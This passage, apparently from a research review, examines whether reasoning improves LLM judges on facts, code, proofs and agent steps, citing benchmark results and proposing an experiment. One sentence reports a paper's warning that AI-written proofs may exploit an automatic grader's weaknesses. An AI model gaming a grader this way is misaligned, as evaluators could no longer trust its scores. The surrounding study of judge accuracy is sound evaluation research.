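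Re-solving therefore predicts a modest gain on factual questions. Under the formula for a re-solving judge, the 9.7-point rise from filler text on the second dataset would add almost 5 points to judging accuracy, provided the judge matched wrong candidates as often as before. Real reasoning should add more than filler text does. The small gains and occasional losses on knowledge questions are therefore mild evidence against re-solving and strong evidence against the view that a known answer is all that matters.

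A judge may gain less from thinking than a solver because it doesn't have to recall the answer, which one of the candidate answers often contains. Calderon and colleagues found that models can recognise facts they fail to produce. GPT-5 retrieved 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. On multiple-choice questions, the reversal did not clearly hurt any of the 13 models. A pair of candidate answers resembles a multiple-choice question, so it may supply much of what a judge would otherwise have to retrieve by thinking. This is an inference from question answering, and a direct test would have to use judges.

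The training explanation also has a little support. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction didn't help on mathematics, perhaps because RLVR had already taught the models to reason well about it. If so, models have had less practice reasoning about facts, but an effect of about one point can explain very little of the gap.

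### Policies, constraints and readable code

A written policy turns a question of values into one of applying rules. RewardBench's safety pairs don't test this well, because they record whether a model refuses the right requests and give the judge no policy to apply. The Netflix annotators did work from written guidelines, and explicit reasoning hardly changed the general-purpose judge's scores on the two sensitivity tasks. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, a rubric improved the 4B judge's safety verdicts more than thinking did. Knowing the standard seems to matter more here than reasoning about it. But the training explanation predicts that reasoning becomes useful once the judge has the rules, and neither study tests reasoning both with and without them.

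Instruction-following tasks are a better test of re-solving, because many different answers can satisfy an instruction and the judge has no single correct answer to match. In Subramanian's experiments, thinking raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 17.4 points on LLMBar, which tests instruction following, and by 18.4 points on JudgeBench. If reasoning helped only through matching, the LLMBar gain should have been much smaller, so checking explains it more easily.

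A judge could also use a program to count. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write and run code while they reason, so they can check exactly whether an answer follows some kinds of instructions. These judges outperformed strong reasoning judges by up to 7.7% when comparing two answers and 6.4% when scoring one. These results cover several kinds of task, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from countable constraints.

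None of these results includes a separate label for prose quality, and the code results have no separate label for readability. Thinking helps judges trace programs, but the labels in CodeJudgeBench come from tests, which give the same result for clear and unreadable code. It is still an open question whether reasoning also helps a judge predict which of two correct programs a colleague would rather maintain.

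### Proofs, which have no final answer to match

A proof is either valid or invalid, but a judge can't determine which by comparing final results, and two valid proofs may share almost no steps. More reasoning still improved GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts in the study of cost-effective proof judging, though it didn't improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides data for comparing proving with grading on the same problems. Its IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 attempted solutions to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each marked from 0 to 7 by a human expert. The judge sees only the problem and the attempt, and must label the attempt "correct", "almost", "partial" or "incorrect". The four categories are about equally common, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

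The third column of the table is a rough prediction from re-solving. It assumes that the judge can prove a share of the problems equal to its score as a prover, grades perfectly on those, and guesses on the rest.

| Model | Score when writing proofs | Predicted grading accuracy | Actual grading accuracy | Average error in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% | 74% | 50.2% | 18.4% |
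| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 53% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 40% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 38% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 11.4% | 34% | 47.3% | 25.2% |

The three weakest provers grade better than predicted, so they must be able to find faults in proofs they couldn't have written. The strongest prover grades much worse than predicted. Some of its errors probably concern partial credit, which depends on marking conventions as well as mathematics. It still has the smallest average error, which penalises confusing "correct" with "incorrect" more than confusing neighbouring categories. With only five models, it is hard to tell how closely proving and grading are related, but grading clearly involves more than proving the result again and comparing.

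Matching against a reference is far easier when the answer is short. Given the known answers, a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 791 of 800 final answers. Luong and colleagues also built a proof grader that receives a reference proof and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averaging over 30 problems hides errors on individual proofs, so these correlations don't show that references make proof grading easy. The grader still missed some high-level logical errors and marked down some correct but unconventional proofs. We would expect the second mistake from a judge that relies too heavily on matching the reference.

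A later paper, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), uses an automatic grader on the same proof benchmark and also warns that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. The paper treats any gap between this grader and human experts as a possible sign that the proofs exploit the grader's weaknesses.

Experts agree less about a proof's reasoning than about its end result. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty and 68.9% on mathematical insight. If grading errors were equally likely on every proof, a true gain of 10 points in a judge's accuracy would be measured as about 9.3 points on the end result and 5.8 on the logic. Disagreement among graders can therefore hide as much of a gain in mathematics as it does on some open-ended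 tasks.

### Steps of computer-use agents

*OSWorld-Pro*, by Wang and colleagues, is especially useful because people judged four aspects of the same steps, and some aspects are easier to check than others. The benchmark has 305 desktop tasks, such as preparing a quarterly review from a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation. Each task consists of subgoals that the agent has to complete in order, 2,814 in all. An agent's record has 55 steps on average, and each step includes a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action. For every step, annotators recorded:

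- target: which subgoal the agent was working towards, if any
- feasibility: whether the environment allowed the agent to complete that subgoal, which a missing file or a software fault could prevent
- progress: whether the step visibly advanced the subgoal
- completion: whether this was the step that first achieved it in full.

The labelling was unusually careful. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and a reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing their work. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps, the task went back for correction. Before any discussion, their Cohen's kappa was 0.987 for target, 0.847 for feasibility, 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

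The table gives the macro-F1 scores of the three GPT-5.6 judges at each level of reasoning effort. The reviewer's score is in brackets after each aspect.

| Aspect | Judge | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (98.4) | Sol | 94.5 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| | Terra | 93.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| | Luna | 90.4 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
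| Feasibility (91.6) | Sol | 67.5 | 65.9 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 61.9 |
| | Terra | 65.2 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| | Luna | 58.9 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| Progress (94.1) | Sol | 69.5 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| | Terra | 67.6 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| | Luna | 53.6 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 52.8 |
| Completion (97.6) | Sol | 67.8 | 86.8 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
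| | Terra | 82.8 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 86.2 | 91.6 | 94.8 |
| | Luna | 81.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 | 86.5 | 89.6 | 93.3 |

At maximum effort, all three judges come close to the reviewer on target and completion, where the screenshots usually show the answer. On completion, the judges improve by 12 to 27 points between no reasoning and maximum effort. This improvement is hard to explain by re-solving, since the judge never carries out the task and has no result of its own to compare.

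On progress, switching from no reasoning to low effort lowers the score by 4.3 points for Sol, 6.3 for Terra and 7.2 for Luna, and Luna's score doesn't recover even at maximum effort. Averaged over the four aspects, low effort is also worse than none for Terra (75.6 against 77.2) and slightly worse for Luna (70.6 against 71.0). Wang and colleagues suggest that a small budget cuts the explicit reasoning short, whereas a judge that writes no reasoning can still process the problem in its hidden layers. The token counts fit the first part of this explanation, since low effort adds only about 7 to 12 tokens per step, compared with 180 to 300 at the maximum.

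Each judge ran once. In early tests, the average score varied by no more than 0.6% between runs, so chance is unlikely to have caused the drops in progress scores. The drops could still come partly from a change in which steps are scored, because progress is scored only on steps where the judge got feasibility right.

Feasibility is the hardest task for the simpler explanations to account for. Whether a subgoal is feasible has a right answer, which someone could establish by trying to complete it, and people mostly agree on that answer. Yet more reasoning made Sol and Terra worse at judging feasibility. The record often doesn't contain the answer. For example, a menu option may seem to be missing until the agent opens the right submenu, and a judge reading the record can't open it.

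Sol's bias towards "feasible" accounts for much of the problem. It labelled only 9.7% of subgoals infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum reasoning, while people labelled 15.3% infeasible. Even if all of Sol's infeasible labels had been right, its score could not have exceeded about 87 without reasoning and 72 at the maximum. If these rates also hold for the steps that count towards the score, Sol's actual scores imply that it recognised roughly 35% of the infeasible cases without reasoning but only 21% at the maximum, while the share of its "infeasible" labels that were right rose from about 56% to 63%. Reasoning seems to have raised Sol's threshold for calling a subgoal infeasible without making it much better at telling feasible subgoals from infeasible ones.

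The training explanation might account for this bias. Problems in RLVR normally have a solution, so a model is rewarded for finding one and rarely for concluding that none exists. A judge trained this way might keep thinking of things the agent could still try. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by adding unsolvable problems to a model's training and measuring the bias again.

The judges also lacked the annotators' instructions. The final prompt asked whether each subgoal was feasible, whether there was progress towards it and whether it was completed, but didn't define these terms. Under the annotators' rules, for example, checking earlier work usually doesn't count as progress, and a step can't make progress on an infeasible subgoal. Some of the judges' errors on progress may therefore come from not knowing these rules. Repeating the test with the full instructions in the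 prompt would show whether reasoning helps more when the judge knows the standard, as the training explanation predicts.

Judges of phone agents show a similar contrast between kinds of criteria. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped as required, but was wrong on 13–16% of criteria about meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. Annotators can also disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), they agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

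### An experiment that would decide more

These comparisons all change several things at once, because the checkable and subjective judgments usually concern different material. A better experiment would use the same answers for both. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 pairs of solutions to math problems, written for beginners. In each pair, one solution reaches the right result and the other doesn't. Five people label which result is right, and five others label which solution explains its method more clearly, ignoring the result. The researchers choose the pairs so that the correct solution is also the clearer one half the time. They also use a separate judge to match the two questions for difficulty.

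The judge then answers each question separately, with and without reasoning, under each of four conditions: no help, the correct result as a reference, a rubric for clarity, and both the reference and the rubric. The rubric might cover whether the solution defines its terms and explains each step. The clarity annotators don't see the rubric.

The table shows the reasoning gains, in points, that we would expect under each explanation if it were the only one at work. The numbers are invented and start from a gain of 12 points on correctness. The agreement ceiling row assumes that two people agree about clarity 66% of the time and that every pair is equally noisy.

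| Explanation | Correctness, no help | Correctness, with reference | Clarity, no help | Clarity, with rubric | Clarity, majority of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solving | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 12 | 6 | 0 or less | 6 | 0 or less |
| Agreement ceiling | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Choice of items | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The "no help" and "with rubric" columns for clarity use one person's label for each pair. Real results would probably be a mixture. For example, gains of 12, 5, 2, 6 and 3 would suggest that training matters most and that disagreement hides part of a small gain on clarity. With a thousand pairs, if reasoning changes the verdict on a fifth of them, each gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two independent gains has a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to distinguish 12 from 6, but not 2 from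 3.

Researchers could also ask the judge a third question, which solution is better overall, to test whether reasoning changes how it weighs correctness against clarity. On pairs where the wrong solution is clearer, they could count how often the judge prefers the correct one, with and without reasoning, and compare both rates with people's choices. If reasoning makes the judge favour correctness more than people do, it could lower agreement with people's overall preferences while improving the judge's answers to the other two questions.

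Judges may still reason in the condition meant to exclude reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that switching off a model's thinking works well on yes-or-no questions but less well as questions become more open-ended, because models then tend to write out some reasoning before they answer. If a judge did this more on clarity than on correctness, the measured gain on clarity would be too small. Allowing only "A" or "B" as a response would prevent this. It would also be useful to replace the judge's reasoning with a repeated phrase, as in Gekhman and colleagues' filler text, because any gain that remained couldn't come from re-solving or checking in words.
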